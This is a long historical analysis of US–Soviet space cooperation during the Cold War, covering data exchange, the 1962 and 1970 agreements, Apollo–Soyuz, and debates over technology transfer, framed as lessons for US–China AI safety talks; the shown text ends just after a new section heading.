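# Sharing safety science with a rival during a technology race: US–Soviet space cooperation and what it suggests for US–China AI talks

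## The space race and US–Soviet contacts, 1957–1991

The space race, a contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to achieve firsts in spaceflight, began on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit. Its best-known period ended on 20 July 1969, when American astronauts landed on the Moon, but the two countries kept competing, with space stations and reusable spacecraft, until the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. During those 34 years, their scientists also exchanged weather readings, medical findings and lunar soil, and in July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The exchange was small for most of the period, and it stopped and restarted with Cold War politics.

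### Why spaceflight became a race

A rocket that can place a satellite in orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Soviet engineers launched Sputnik on a military missile, and the US Army used one of its own to launch the first American satellite, Explorer 1, in January 1958. Each launch therefore also demonstrated military reach, and both governments treated their launchers as secret. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the 1975 docking (Ezell and Ezell 1978), a US Department of Defense spokesman accepted a scientific satellite in 1955, before either country had launched one, on the understanding that its orbit would be public and "the means of launching would be classified".

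The Soviet Union depended more than the United States on intercontinental missiles, which travel through space, because it had no equivalent to the American bases in Britain, Western Europe and the Middle East. When President Eisenhower proposed in 1958 to reserve space for peaceful uses, Premier Nikolai Bulganin replied that he would discuss it only as part of a wider agreement to ban nuclear weapons and remove foreign bases. According to Ezell and Ezell, Soviet leaders saw the proposal as an attempt to take away their one answer to American nuclear forces. Soviet negotiators kept linking space to disarmament for years.

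Prestige mattered as well, because people around the world took each first as evidence for the political system behind it. Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, argued in 1955 that launching an American satellite had become "a race we cannot afford to lose". In 1958 a government advisory committee recommended landing people on the Moon ahead of the Soviets to establish Western technological supremacy. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, cites surveys taken after Sputnik that found little immediate alarm among Americans, and blames the later panic on newspapers and Eisenhower's opponents. John F. Kennedy campaigned on that alarm in the 1960 election.

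Secrecy could hide whether the other side was racing at all. In October 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said his country had no intention of joining a race to the Moon, and Kennedy's officials believed him. Soviet engineers then tried to get there in a secret programme and failed, according to the foreword to NASA's edition of *Rockets and People*, the memoirs of the Soviet engineer Boris Chertok. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, still had to use a conjectural drawing of the Soviet Moon rocket in its *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, because Soviet officials had never released any data on it.

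### Who ran the two programmes

Congress created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in 1958 as a civilian agency, in line with Eisenhower's wish to keep the military side of the Cold War out of space as far as possible. Its founding Act requires it both to preserve American leadership in space science and technology and to cooperate with other nations, two duties that are in tension. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, compared space to Janus, the Roman god who looks in two directions. Because the Pentagon had its own space programme, NASA could publish much of its work. It still depended on the White House, which set policy towards Moscow, and on Congress, which voted its budget.

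The Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA. Foreigners dealt with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, a state institution whose members travelled, gave papers and signed agreements. The rockets came from design bureaus, engineering organisations that each worked under a chief designer and often competed. At first, a state committee for military technology ordered the spacecraft, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of the Soviet programme. In March 1965 the government set up a ministry for rockets and spacecraft under the unrevealing name Ministry of General Machine-Building.

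The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the arms industries, was above the ministry, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was above the commission. Both intervened in detail. Siddiqi (2011), in *Cosmic Contradictions*, dates the Politburo's approval of the first satellite project to 8 August 1955, ten days after the White House announced an American one. According to NASA's history *Challenge to Apollo*, the government sided against the designer Vladimir Chelomey in 1965 when his bureau fell behind on a flight around the Moon.

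The leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences could discuss a joint project but had no authority to accept it. In May 1970 Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, suggested to them in Moscow that the two countries build a common docking mechanism. Ezell and Ezell report that the Soviet leaders told him they were sympathetic but would have to refer the matter to higher authorities. The minister of General Machine-Building had already recommended talks with NASA to the Military-Industrial Commission that April, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Ministry of General Machine-Building*, and approval came in May.

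Each side had trouble understanding how the other organised its space programme. American intelligence analysts wrote in *The Soviet Space Research Program*, a study since declassified, that civilian and military authorities "appear" to divide the work. The Soviets sent their reply to Handler's suggestion to Handler himself, and may have supposed that NASA worked under his academy, which is an advisory body of scientists with no spacecraft.

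### The dates side by side

| Year | Race | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Sputnik 1 (4 October 1957); Explorer 1 (31 January 1958) | International Geophysical Year |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin becomes the first person in space (12 April) | |
| 1962 | | NASA and the Soviet Academy agree to work on weather satellites, the Earth's magnetic field and satellite communications (8 June) |
| 1965 | | NASA and the Soviet Academy agree to publish a joint study of space biology and medicine |
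| 1969 | Apollo 11 lands on the Moon (20 July) | |
| 1971 | Salyut 1, the first space station (19 April) | NASA and the Soviet Academy sign a broader agreement and set up five joint working groups (January) |
| 1972 | | President Nixon and Premier Kosygin sign a five-year agreement between governments (24 May) |
| 1975 | | Apollo and Soyuz dock in orbit (17 July) |
| 1977 | Salyut 6, a station built for long stays (29 September) | The two governments renew the 1972 agreement for five years (May) |
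| 1981 | First flight of the US Space Shuttle (12 April) | |
| 1982 | Salyut 7, the last of the series (19 April) | The United States lets the agreement lapse |
| 1987 | | The two governments sign a new agreement (15 April) |

The joint working groups of 1971 were standing teams of specialists from both countries, each responsible for one technical subject. NASA and the Soviet Academy made the agreements of 1962, 1965 and 1971. Those of 1972, 1977 and 1987 bound the two governments, which gave them more weight but also tied them more closely to the state of US–Soviet relations.

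Before the Moon landing, the two sides had formally agreed on little more than the 1962 projects and the medical study. In the eight years after it, they signed the broader agreements of 1971 and 1972, flew a joint mission and renewed the 1972 agreement. The dates alone cannot show whether they cooperated more because the Moon race had been won, as many in Washington expected in 1969. The race ended just as détente began, the easing of US–Soviet tension that lasted from about 1969 to 1979, and Soviet crewed flight was turning towards stations in Earth orbit at the same time.

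### Safety-relevant science

The two sides exchanged both ordinary research and safety-relevant science, meaning data, methods or findings that help whichever side has them prevent accidents or protect people. Examples of safety-relevant science include radiation levels along a flight path, the effects of weightlessness on the heart and bones, the causes of a crash, and satellite pictures of an approaching storm.

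A government can share safety science in the form of results, methods or designs. Results are measurements and the conclusions drawn from them. Methods are ways of getting and checking results, such as procedures for calibrating an instrument or running a test. Designs are drawings and specifications of the hardware.

The discovery of the Van Allen radiation belts in 1958 shows how measurements can mislead people who don't know how the instrument behaves. The Geiger counter on Explorer 1 gave normal readings up to about 1,000 kilometres. Higher up the count rose steeply, and at times it fell to almost zero. The physicist James Van Allen worked out that intense radiation had overloaded the counter, as NASA's *The National Academy of Sciences and the Scientific Harvest, 1957-1959* describes. He announced the finding at a scientific meeting that May. It was a warning for anyone planning to send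 a crew that high, but a reader with only the figures could have mistaken the most dangerous region for the safest. Neither the figures nor an account of the counter would have helped anyone build the rocket.

Sharing results usually carries the least risk of technology transfer, meaning a rival's gain in capability from what it learns through an exchange, and sharing designs carries the most. Sharing methods falls in between, since it lets the other side's laboratories make the next discovery themselves. But some results have military uses too. Scientists tracking the small American satellite Vanguard 1 learned that the Earth is slightly pear-shaped, and better knowledge of the Earth's shape and gravity also helps missiles hit their targets.

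### The International Geophysical Year

The first attempt at exchange, the International Geophysical Year (IGY), began before NASA existed. From July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from 67 countries took coordinated measurements of the Earth, its oceans and atmosphere, and the Sun. Much of the data from a similar effort in 1932 had disappeared in the Second World War. According to NOAA's *Rockets, Radar, and Computers*, the organisers therefore resolved that scientists in every country should have access to all observations. They set up World Data Centers to hold copies, including one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

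On the ground the rule worked fairly well. *Aspects of the Soviet IGY* (Bulkeley, 2008) reconstructs the Soviet part of the programme using Russian archives. Soviet scientists ran 223 of the 2,456 stations, more than any country except the United States. An American survey in May 1959 rated the flow of Soviet data above the world average in several disciplines, though weak on auroras and glaciers. However, Soviet oceanographers carefully separated IGY measurements, which they would send abroad, from "internal observations" made under the Five-Year Plan.

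The Soviet data centre was responsible for rocket and satellite data, but when its staff drew up a tally in 1960 of everything they had sent and received, they listed none in either column. Before the launches, Soviet scientists had offered only outlines of their plans. When they presented their satellite programme in June 1957, Richard Porter, who chaired the American satellite panel, noted twelve points on which his side had given information and the Soviets had not.

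Secrecy explains much of the Soviet silence about satellite plans, but Bulkeley's archival work shows that the Soviet IGY committee also had little to tell. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh ran the satellite project through separate channels. In August 1955 Korolev was promoting it to officials as a chance to beat the Americans by launching just before the IGY began, but the committee did not bring in one of his allies until the end of 1956. Ezell and Ezell describe Soviet representatives sitting without comment through the debate at the 1954 Rome assembly, where delegates approved the idea of a satellite. Bulkeley found that the delegation had spent most of that week visiting volcano and earthquake institutes in southern Italy, came back for the closing session, and had no instructions on satellites.

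Some of the failures were on the Western side. In the summer of 1957, the Soviet magazine *Radio* published details of Sputnik's signals for amateur listeners, but Western observers missed them. The head of the Soviet committee also sent the tracking frequencies to Washington about six weeks before the conference held there during launch week. The letter arrived, but nobody passed the frequencies to the satellite panel, which badly needed them.

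The longest argument was over whether a ground station that picked up signals from another country's satellite should send the raw recording to the satellite's owner, and how soon. The Soviet Union needed foreign stations more, especially in the southern hemisphere, so it had more to gain from a generous rule. Negotiators tried to settle the question in Moscow in January 1958 and again that summer, but the guide to data exchange published in 1959 still recorded their disagreement.

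Scientists had reasons to withhold data that had nothing to do with missiles. The American panel expected its Soviet counterparts to release nothing until they had finished their analysis, and according to NASA's account, it put off asking for an exchange. American researchers also worried about losing their own discoveries. John Simpson, a physicist at the University of Chicago, warned that foreigners could exploit American data unless the government paid Americans to analyse it first.

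Opinions of the IGY differ mostly because people are judging different parts of it. Cross stresses the free movement of data and the thousands of scientists who worked across the Cold War divide, and the station records support her view for the programme as a whole. The Office of Technology Assessment called space the most disappointing part, and the data centre's empty columns support that. Scientists followed the IGY's rule of openness for instruments on the ground but largely ignored it for instruments launched on missiles, although the rule covered both.

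American and Soviet officials later cooperated better in some fields, for some years. American and Chinese officials opened talks on AI safety in 2026, and they too are dealing with knowledge that can make a system both safer and more capable. Under what conditions did the Cold War rivals share safety-relevant science, and do those conditions hold for AI?

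## Choosing a subject both rivals will accept

Between 1961 and 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed many subjects for exchange, but refused most of each other's proposals. The merits of a subject cannot fully explain these decisions, because Soviet officials ignored an invitation to work on weather satellites in 1961 and accepted one in 1962.

| Proposal and answer | Hazard or benefit shared | What each side would have had to reveal | Who was ahead |
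|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesner panel's list, 1961: refused | Lower costs, less dangerous competition | Little for weather work, a great deal for a Moon flight | Soviet Union in rockets, United States in satellite science |
| Weather satellites, 1962: accepted | Forecasts and storm warnings | Cloud pictures and orbits | United States, which had flown weather satellites since 1960 |
| Mapping the Earth's magnetic field, 1962: accepted | Knowledge of the field that traps radiation around the Earth | Instrument readings | Neither clearly |
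| Echo II radio tests, 1962: accepted | Long-distance communication | How well its ground stations worked | United States |
| Joint Moon expedition, 1963: not taken up | Cost and risk of the landing | Rockets, spacecraft and schedules | Soviet Union in hours of crewed flight, though it had no approved landing programme |
| Rescue and return of astronauts, 1968: accepted | A crew forced down in foreign territory | Almost nothing | Unsettled, with the Moon race still open |
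| Common docking mechanism, 1970: accepted | A crew stranded in orbit | Docking hardware, cabin air, radio links, flight procedures | United States |

### From the 1961 list to the 1962 agreement

In January 1961 President Kennedy invited the Soviet Union to join American work on weather prediction, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus. He then set up a panel under his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to find joint projects. *Paper Prepared in the Department of State* sets out a draft of the proposals, which were meant to be as acceptable as possible to Moscow and to leave little room for misunderstanding. It also calls for starting early in fields where "unchecked competition may ultimately be dangerous as well as wasteful", including crewed exploration of the Moon. According to the *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, Soviet officials showed no interest in any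 of the proposals and still wanted disarmament settled first.

The answer changed a year later. On 21 February 1962, the day after John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, Khrushchev wrote to congratulate Kennedy and suggested that the two countries pool their efforts. Kennedy sent a list of projects on 7 March, and Khrushchev replied with his own on 20 March. Both leaders named weather satellites, communications satellites, the magnetic field, space medicine and the tracking of spacecraft. Khrushchev added a pact on rescuing crews and some questions of space law.

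Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences cut these lists down to three projects in New York that March and in Geneva from late May. The two countries would exchange pictures and data from their own weather satellites, and later coordinate the launches. Each would also launch a satellite to map the magnetic field, in complementary orbits. Finally, Soviet stations would take part in radio tests with Echo II, a large inflated sphere that NASA planned to put in orbit. Echo II only reflected signals, so it held no relay equipment for a partner to study.

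Neither side put its instruments in the other's spacecraft in any of these projects. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, had wanted this separation, with both sides working in parallel and trading results. Eugene Skolnikoff, a former White House science aide, later complained that NASA had chosen only what suited it and had avoided real joint research. According to *The Partnership*, Frutkin did not dispute the facts but thought NASA should propose what was possible, however undramatic. His position is hard to fault after the failure of the 1961 list.

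The negotiators dropped tracking, joint observation of space probes, and space medicine. In *Bilateral Talks Concerning US-USSR Cooperation in Outer Space Activities* (1962), McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, relayed the president's approval of a State Department report on the talks. The report describes the Soviets as "quite anxious" to conclude the three agreements, but uninterested in tracking and probably also in probes. The omission of space medicine is more surprising, because both leaders had proposed it and it bears more directly on a crew's survival than anything the negotiators kept, but Frutkin found the Soviet side hesitant.

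One likely reason is that the Soviet Union had more medical data to give. By late 1963 its cosmonauts had flown about 380 hours and American astronauts slightly more than 50, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*, so most of the shared data would have been Soviet. The United States was ahead in weather and communications satellites. If this explanation is right, Soviet negotiators chose the fields where they would receive more than they gave. No Soviet document confirms this reasoning, and the Soviet Union did agree to a joint medical study in 1965.

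### The Moon offer

On 20 September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech to the United Nations. His aide Arthur Schlesinger had added the idea to a draft on impulse, unaware that Kennedy had already suggested it to Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Nobody had worked out who would build what. Three days before the speech Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, said publicly that he trembled at the thought of joining two countries' equipment. *The Partnership* reports that his engineers already had trouble with the hundreds of connections between rockets and spacecraft built by American firms.

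In early 1964 Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that the Americans knew too little about the Soviet programme to tell what it might contribute, while Soviet engineers could learn a good deal about American hardware from advertisements and technical reports. Serious planning would therefore have had to begin with a detailed Soviet account of its own technology, which meant Moscow giving up its secrecy before it had received anything new in return.

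Accounts differ on how the Soviet Union responded. Cross writes that Khrushchev accepted the idea in principle and that the heads of the two space agencies signed an agreement to that effect. Other evidence casts doubt on this. A State Department intelligence memo she quotes predicted that Khrushchev would approve in vague terms and avoid any obligation, and the Soviet press virtually ignored the speech. NASA told President Johnson on 30 April 1964 that there had been no Soviet response (NASA 1964).

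Khrushchev may still have been tempted. His son Sergei wrote that he was generally receptive, but that the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled Soviet missiles, were firmly opposed, and that Khrushchev had no personal tie to Johnson after Kennedy's death that November. The Soviet Union also had no landing programme to merge with Apollo. Sergei Korolev's engineers were only studying one in the autumn of 1963, and the government did not make it a priority until 3 August 1964. After that, it had its own programme to protect. According to an editorial note in a NASA document collection, the August decision is why nothing came of the smaller lunar projects that NASA suggested in January 1964. Kennedy's offer also faced opposition in Washington, where Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

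### Rescue on the ground and in orbit

Khrushchev's rescue pact took six years to conclude. The Soviet delegation submitted a draft to the United Nations in April 1963, soon after reports that the next American astronaut would pass over China, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*. By August the wider talks on space law had stalled because the Soviet Union insisted on a ban on gathering intelligence from space, according to *Space Co-operation Details Awaited* (1963) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. The United States relied on spy satellites and would not accept the ban.

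The agreement that both countries signed in April 1968 contains no such ban. A state that learns of a crew in distress must notify the launching country and the UN Secretary-General. If the crew comes down on its territory, the state must rescue and promptly return them. It must also return hardware when the launching country asks, at that country's expense. Neither side had to disclose how its spacecraft worked, except for details that would identify a lost object, and either might one day need the other's help.

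The 1968 agreement could do little for a crew stuck in orbit, because a rescue spacecraft would have to dock with theirs and American and Soviet docking gear was incompatible. Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, raised the problem with Blagonravov over dinner in New York on 24 April 1970, a week after the Apollo 13 crew had returned in a damaged spacecraft. When Philip Handler raised it with the Soviet Academy that May, he described the plot of *Marooned*, a 1969 American film in which a cosmonaut brings oxygen to stranded astronauts. He recalled that his hosts were visibly shocked that an American film had a Soviet hero.

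The *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* dates the Soviet acceptance to that May, but the letters in *The Partnership* place it later. On 11 July the Soviet ambassador asked Handler to meet one of his diplomats, who then told Handler that the Academy was prepared to discuss docking. The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, wrote to Paine on 11 September to propose talks in Moscow.

### Three explanations

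One view is that the political climate decides whether rivals cooperate, and the subject their scientists have ready hardly matters. Space is a symbol that leaders agree to share when they want to show that relations are improving, and the scientists wait for permission. Soviet writers explained their own country's conduct this way. G. S. Khozin wrote in 1976 that the Cold War had kept cooperation small in the 1960s and that better relations had allowed it to grow. The Soviet turn toward cooperation in 1962 also fits this view. Soviet officials began to talk of cooperating with other nations in science and trade at the Communist Party congress of October 1961, four months before Glenn flew, and in December the Soviet Union backed a UN resolution on cooperation in space.

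**A rival's interest in sharing depends on its position in the race.** A country that is ahead has little to gain from sharing, so its interest should rise as it loses its lead and falls behind. NASA's administrator James Webb said in the 1960s that Moscow might become readier to cooperate as the American lead grew. *Time* explained Khrushchev's letter this way in 1962, saying that Moscow had "loftily rejected" American offers while it was ahead and made a tentative approach once Glenn had orbited. The winner's attitude changes too. The space policy scholar John Logsdon, interviewed by Allie Hutchison for *Inverse* on the fiftieth anniversary of the 1972 agreement, argues that the United States could treat cooperation as a symbol of peace once it had landed on the Moon.

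Rivals are most likely to accept a subject that addresses a narrow danger they share. In spaceflight, each side wants its own crews to live and loses no ground in the race by helping to save the other's. Critics at home find such a project hard to oppose, and it may reveal little to the other side. CSIS's *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today* proposes that American and Chinese spacecraft be able to dock with each other, and argues that this work would involve only technology and skill that China already has.

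The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest test for the political explanation. Dryden and Blagonravov agreed their text on 8 June 1962, subject to approval by both governments. Keldysh sent his formal letter on 18 October, four days before Kennedy told the public about the missiles. Webb replied on 30 October, two days after Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them. The White House had ordered "no further action" until it had settled the Cuban question, and the two governments delayed their announcement until 5 December, but neither government asked to change the projects. *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (National Security Archive, 2021) reports that in November a Soviet envoy, Georgy Zhukov, and Kennedy's adviser John McCloy were already mentioning space as an area for cooperation.

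The political explanation may still hold, because the negotiators had done the substantive work in calmer months and the crisis was short. This suggests that a finished, modest text can survive a shock that would have stopped a negotiation. Kennedy's Moon offer is harder to explain this way, because it failed even though he made it weeks after the signing of the nuclear test ban treaty, when relations were better than they had been for years.

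Relative position is a poor explanation for Soviet decisions on cooperation if it means who was ahead overall. The Soviet shift toward cooperation began before Glenn's flight, and even after that flight the Soviet Union still had the bigger rockets and the longer flights. After the Moon landing, when the American lead was clearest, Paine offered Soviet scientists a place in the Viking mission to Mars. Keldysh declined in December 1969 because, he said, their instruments would only duplicate American measurements. Months later the Academy accepted docking as a subject for cooperation, though neither country's overall position had changed. Relative position explains more when the two countries are compared field by field, as with the satellites of 1962.

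Shared danger helps explain the rescue agreement of 1968, which the two governments signed during the Vietnam War and four months before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia. But it is a poor explanation for what happened in 1962, when only the weather project offered much direct protection to anyone and cooperation on space medicine failed. It also can't explain why the rescue agreement came when it did, since a crew could have been stranded in orbit at any time since 1961.

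### Why Moscow said yes to docking in 1970

Some Western observers attributed the Soviet acceptance to technical need. Soyuz 3 failed to dock with Soyuz 2 in 1968, and in October 1969 three Soyuz craft flew together but the two that were meant to dock did not. The new Soviet goal was space stations, which crews could use only if they could dock with them. The Americans had docked reliably for years, so the Soviets had something to learn from them.

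The case is weaker than it looks. Soviet spacecraft had docked successfully, with crews aboard, in January 1969. The failures came in steering two craft together. A new latch would not have fixed that, although Keldysh also proposed discussing rendezvous systems.

The order of events also suggests that the Soviet decision to cooperate was political. The day after the Moon landing, Premier Kosygin told former vice president Hubert Humphrey that he wanted wider talks on space. When Handler arrived in Moscow in May 1970, his hosts were already preparing three proposals: more exchange of scientific data, a unified system of communication with spacecraft, and wider use of weather satellites. Docking was not among them. It seems that Soviet leaders had already decided to cooperate and that the Americans then proposed a better subject.

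Docking was a better subject partly because it offered the Soviet Union prestige. Having just lost the race to the Moon, it would meet the United States in orbit as an equal, and American critics of the 1975 flight complained that the United States had paid for that. American help with docking was probably a bonus. The wish for better relations explains the timing of the Soviet decision, while prestige and the needs of space stations explain why docking appealed. The danger to crews gave both governments a reason they could state in public.

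### Questions to ask of a subject

A proposer cannot do much about the political climate, but can choose what to have ready when it improves. The record of 1961 to 1970 suggests these questions:

1. **Does the rival have a programme on this subject that it can still change?** In 1963 the Soviet Union had no approved Moon landing to combine with Apollo. In 1962 Blagonravov gave the opposite reason for avoiding joint flights, saying that current programmes were too far along to coordinate.
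2. **In this particular field, who would give more?** If the answer is the rival, the proposer needs to offer something else of value alongside.
3. **Can each side do its part at home, with its own equipment?** Kennedy's tracking proposal would have put American equipment on Soviet soil, with Soviet technicians to run it, and Soviet equipment in the United States. The Soviets never took it up.
4. **Does the subject bring in a quarrel that scientists cannot settle?** Blagonravov refused experiments with high-altitude balloons because the Americans had used balloons to drop leaflets over Eastern Europe. When he raised spy satellites, Dryden answered that he had authority only over technical matters, and the two men went on to the projects they could agree.
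5. **Is there an international programme to put it in?** In Rusk's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, the secretary of state reported in May 1962 that the Soviets preferred to work inside bodies such as the World Meteorological Organization, once the two countries had agreed privately. This also helped Washington, which did not want other partners to think that a deal with Moscow would displace them.
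6. **Is the offer specific enough to answer?** Soviet officials called the Moon proposal too general to act on. In September 1970 Paine suggested that a Soviet craft dock with Skylab, the American space station due for launch in 1973. He did not expect them to accept, but he wanted to avoid long talks in which everyone agreed to cooperate and nothing happened.
7. **Can the rival consider it in private?** In 1962 Soviet diplomats asked for limits on press coverage, because fruitful talks could not take place "in a goldfish bowl". Handler promised in Moscow to say nothing to reporters until he had a reply. Kennedy made his Moon offer in front of the General Assembly, where Khrushchev could not explore it without appearing to have accepted.

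## Deciding what to share and what to withhold

NASA published its civilian work by default, so once the two countries had agreed on a subject, officials in Washington had to decide what to withhold. Officials in Moscow had to decide what to release, since a Soviet scientist could have trouble getting permission even to mail a technical paper abroad.

### What each side gave and kept back

The main items on both sides, in joint projects and outside them, were these:

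| Matter | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Withheld launcher designs and never displayed or described its Moon rocket | Published a good deal about civilian rockets but controlled exports of guidance equipment |
| Flight plans | Announced most flights only after launch, but gave NASA the Apollo–Soyuz schedule | Announced NASA flights in advance but hid the purpose of its spy satellites |
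| People and places | Kept Sergei Korolev's name secret until he died in 1966, and named its launch site after a town some 300 kilometres away | Named NASA's managers and centres, but kept the existence of its spy satellite office secret until 1992 |
| Docking and cabin air | Showed its docking hardware and described changes to the air system in Soyuz | Showed its docking hardware, and sent the results of the talks to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) before approving them |
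| Radio | Disclosed the equipment that had to work with Apollo's | Arranged training for Soviet specialists and lent them an Apollo transceiver |
| Science | Gave lunar soil and medical data, but treated some results as state secrets | Gave lunar soil and medical data, but downgraded or replaced some instruments |

The Soviet Union withheld so much about rockets because the military largely ran its space programme. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) describes how the air force trained cosmonauts and recovered their capsules, the Strategic Rocket Forces launched them, and senior officials held military and civilian duties at once. Because no civilian agency was separate from the missile forces, officials could not easily release information about the space programme without also revealing something about missiles.

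Some Americans told the Office of Technology Assessment that particular Soviet institutes had surprised them with their frankness. Others complained that their counterparts brought little data to meetings, did not send their best scientists and withheld their papers until the day of the meeting. Knowing Russian helped, as did personal style, but the office attributed most of the difference to Soviet decisions unrelated to the project.

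The United States was most protective of guidance, the instruments and computers that steer a rocket, because guidance largely determines how close a missile lands to its target. The State Department's list of controlled munitions covered missiles and the equipment that steers them. Washington withheld help with missiles even from allies, so it was not going to offer it to Moscow. In April 1964 President Johnson's National Security Action Memorandum 294 barred government agencies from helping France build its own strategic nuclear delivery systems, whether by sharing information, selling equipment or doing joint research.

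The United States could be as secretive about satellites as the Soviet Union. From 1959 it launched its first photographic spy satellites under the name Discoverer and described them as a scientific and engineering programme. It did not declassify the real programme, Corona, until 1995.

Equipment for joint projects was harder to judge, because much of it was "dual use", with both civilian and military applications. The Defense Department drew up a list of militarily critical technologies to help officials decide, but a National Academy of Sciences panel wanted it cut drastically, to those that really were critical. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, agencies sometimes responded to an objection by lowering the equipment's technical specifications or finding a substitute. Scientists who knew how uneasy the subject made people also censored themselves before anyone reviewed their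 proposals.

Another method was to seal a sensitive instrument in a "black box" so that the partner could connect it without seeing inside. French planners, who also flew experiments with the Soviet Union, disagreed with American planners about how well this worked. As a further check on the docking project, NASA let the CIA comment on the results of a meeting with Soviet engineers. Jacob Smart, the NASA official who dealt with the Pentagon and other agencies, sent the CIA the results on 10 December 1971, four days after the meeting ended. According to Smart's *Summary of Results of the Joint US/USSR Working Group Meetings* (1971), any CIA comments were due by 24 January, when NASA planned to approve the recommendations.

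### Secrets that hid weakness

A rival's secrets may be embarrassing rather than valuable, as some of the Soviet Union's were. Its N1 Moon rocket flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. When American astronauts reached the Moon, Soviet officials said there had never been a race and congratulated the United States on matching what their own country had already achieved.

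American spy satellites had photographed the N1's launch pads and later the rocket itself, so the CIA knew more about it than the public did. American intelligence also had reason to say little, since discussing the N1 openly would have shown how much the satellites could see.

Secrecy made it hard to tell whether a partner was unwilling to share or unable to. Soviet weather data in the 1960s arrived late and was poorer than the Americans had expected. The *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* attributes this partly to Soviet intransigence and partly to equipment that could not process the data well enough. A partner that hides its equipment problems looks as though it is cheating, and it loses the chance to get help or a lighter task.

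Even around the time of the joint flight, Washington did not know some basic facts about the Soviet space program. The CIA's list of questions to look into included how much Moscow had spent on space, how many of its space workers were military, and how far it used Soyuz flights for intelligence.

In June 1975 Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a Senate subcommittee that he did not think the Soviets could manage two missions at once. They already had two cosmonauts aboard the space station Salyut 4, and the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight was six weeks away. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat and persistent critic of NASA's budget, had the testimony declassified and called for a delay.

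NASA's technical director for the flight, Glynn Lunney, had raised the same matter with his Soviet counterpart, Konstantin Bushuyev. According to *The Partnership*, Bushuyev told him that separate teams in separate control centres would run the two missions, and that the joint flight would have priority if both needed the same ground station. NASA calculated that this would happen only twice, once for about half a minute and once for about a minute and a half. Lunney learned from Bushuyev what the CIA had been trying to estimate from outside, although he had to take Bushuyev's word about the control centres.

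### What the Soviets learned from Apollo–Soyuz

Critics of the flight said that the United States was giving away its technology. NASA easily answered this charge as it applied to hardware. Apollo was making its last flight, and the Space Shuttle would carry newer radios than the transceiver NASA had lent. NASA had no evidence that Soviet engineers ever took the transceiver apart. Thomas Stafford, the American commander, and his colleagues thought that even if the engineers had done so, they would have gained little without factories able to make the components.

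The critics' best argument, and a serious one, was that the Soviets were learning management from the Americans. On the eve of the launch Proxmire released a list of findings that he attributed to CIA data. According to the list, the Soviet Union was behind in communications, quality control, computerised functions, handling emergencies and changing a mission in flight. The list also included "some technology flow" to the Soviets, greater risk in future joint missions, and the main Soviet gain, which had come from watching how Americans ran a programme. A country that can build large rockets but struggles to coordinate thousands of suppliers has more to learn from American scheduling than from American hardware, and what its engineers learn about running big projects will serve missile programmes too. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping this kind of learning, because nobody ships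 anything.

Some observers consulted by the Office of Technology Assessment also raised command and control. They mentioned the experimental relay system that NASA used to pass data between spacecraft and ground for the astronauts' safety. Armed forces need to communicate with distant units, so this kind of safety technology has military uses too.

Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, accepted part of this. He thought the Soviets had learned how complex an American spacecraft was and, above all, "how we manage programs". But he doubted that they could use this knowledge, because NASA's way of tying schedules, budgets and operations together did not fit the way Soviet organisations worked. Stafford agreed. Kraft also said that NASA had learned things about the Soviet programme that it probably would not have learned otherwise. Both men had worked on the flight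 and gave their interviews within a year of it, so they were hardly neutral, but they had seen the Soviet organisation more closely than the critics had.

Later assessments found little harm, though some offer stronger evidence than others. The Congressional Research Service reported in 1980 that there was "no evidence to date of any harmful effects" to either side from the joint space projects. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because an American analyst was unlikely to see a borrowed idea in use inside a Soviet design bureau. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson studied scientific exchanges in general and concluded that openness served American security better than secrecy. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had yet studied technology transfer through space cooperation in particular.

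A better guide is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a US government report published in September 1985 that drew on information about what the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission had asked its collectors to get. The report judged that from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, NASA documents and NASA-funded contractor studies were the most important Soviet source of unclassified aerospace material, and that they had saved the designers of the Soviet space shuttle years of work. Most of these documents were open to anyone. If the report is right, the critics were correct that Moscow was learning from NASA but wrong about the main route, and cancelling Apollo–Soyuz would have stopped only a small part of that learning.

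The Pentagon does not seem to have regarded the flight as a loss. Whelan's *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space* quotes the Pentagon's research director, Malcolm Currie, calling it a "major cooperative achievement". But Currie was praising the cooperation, and his remark can't replace a study of what leaked.

### A lock for nuclear weapons

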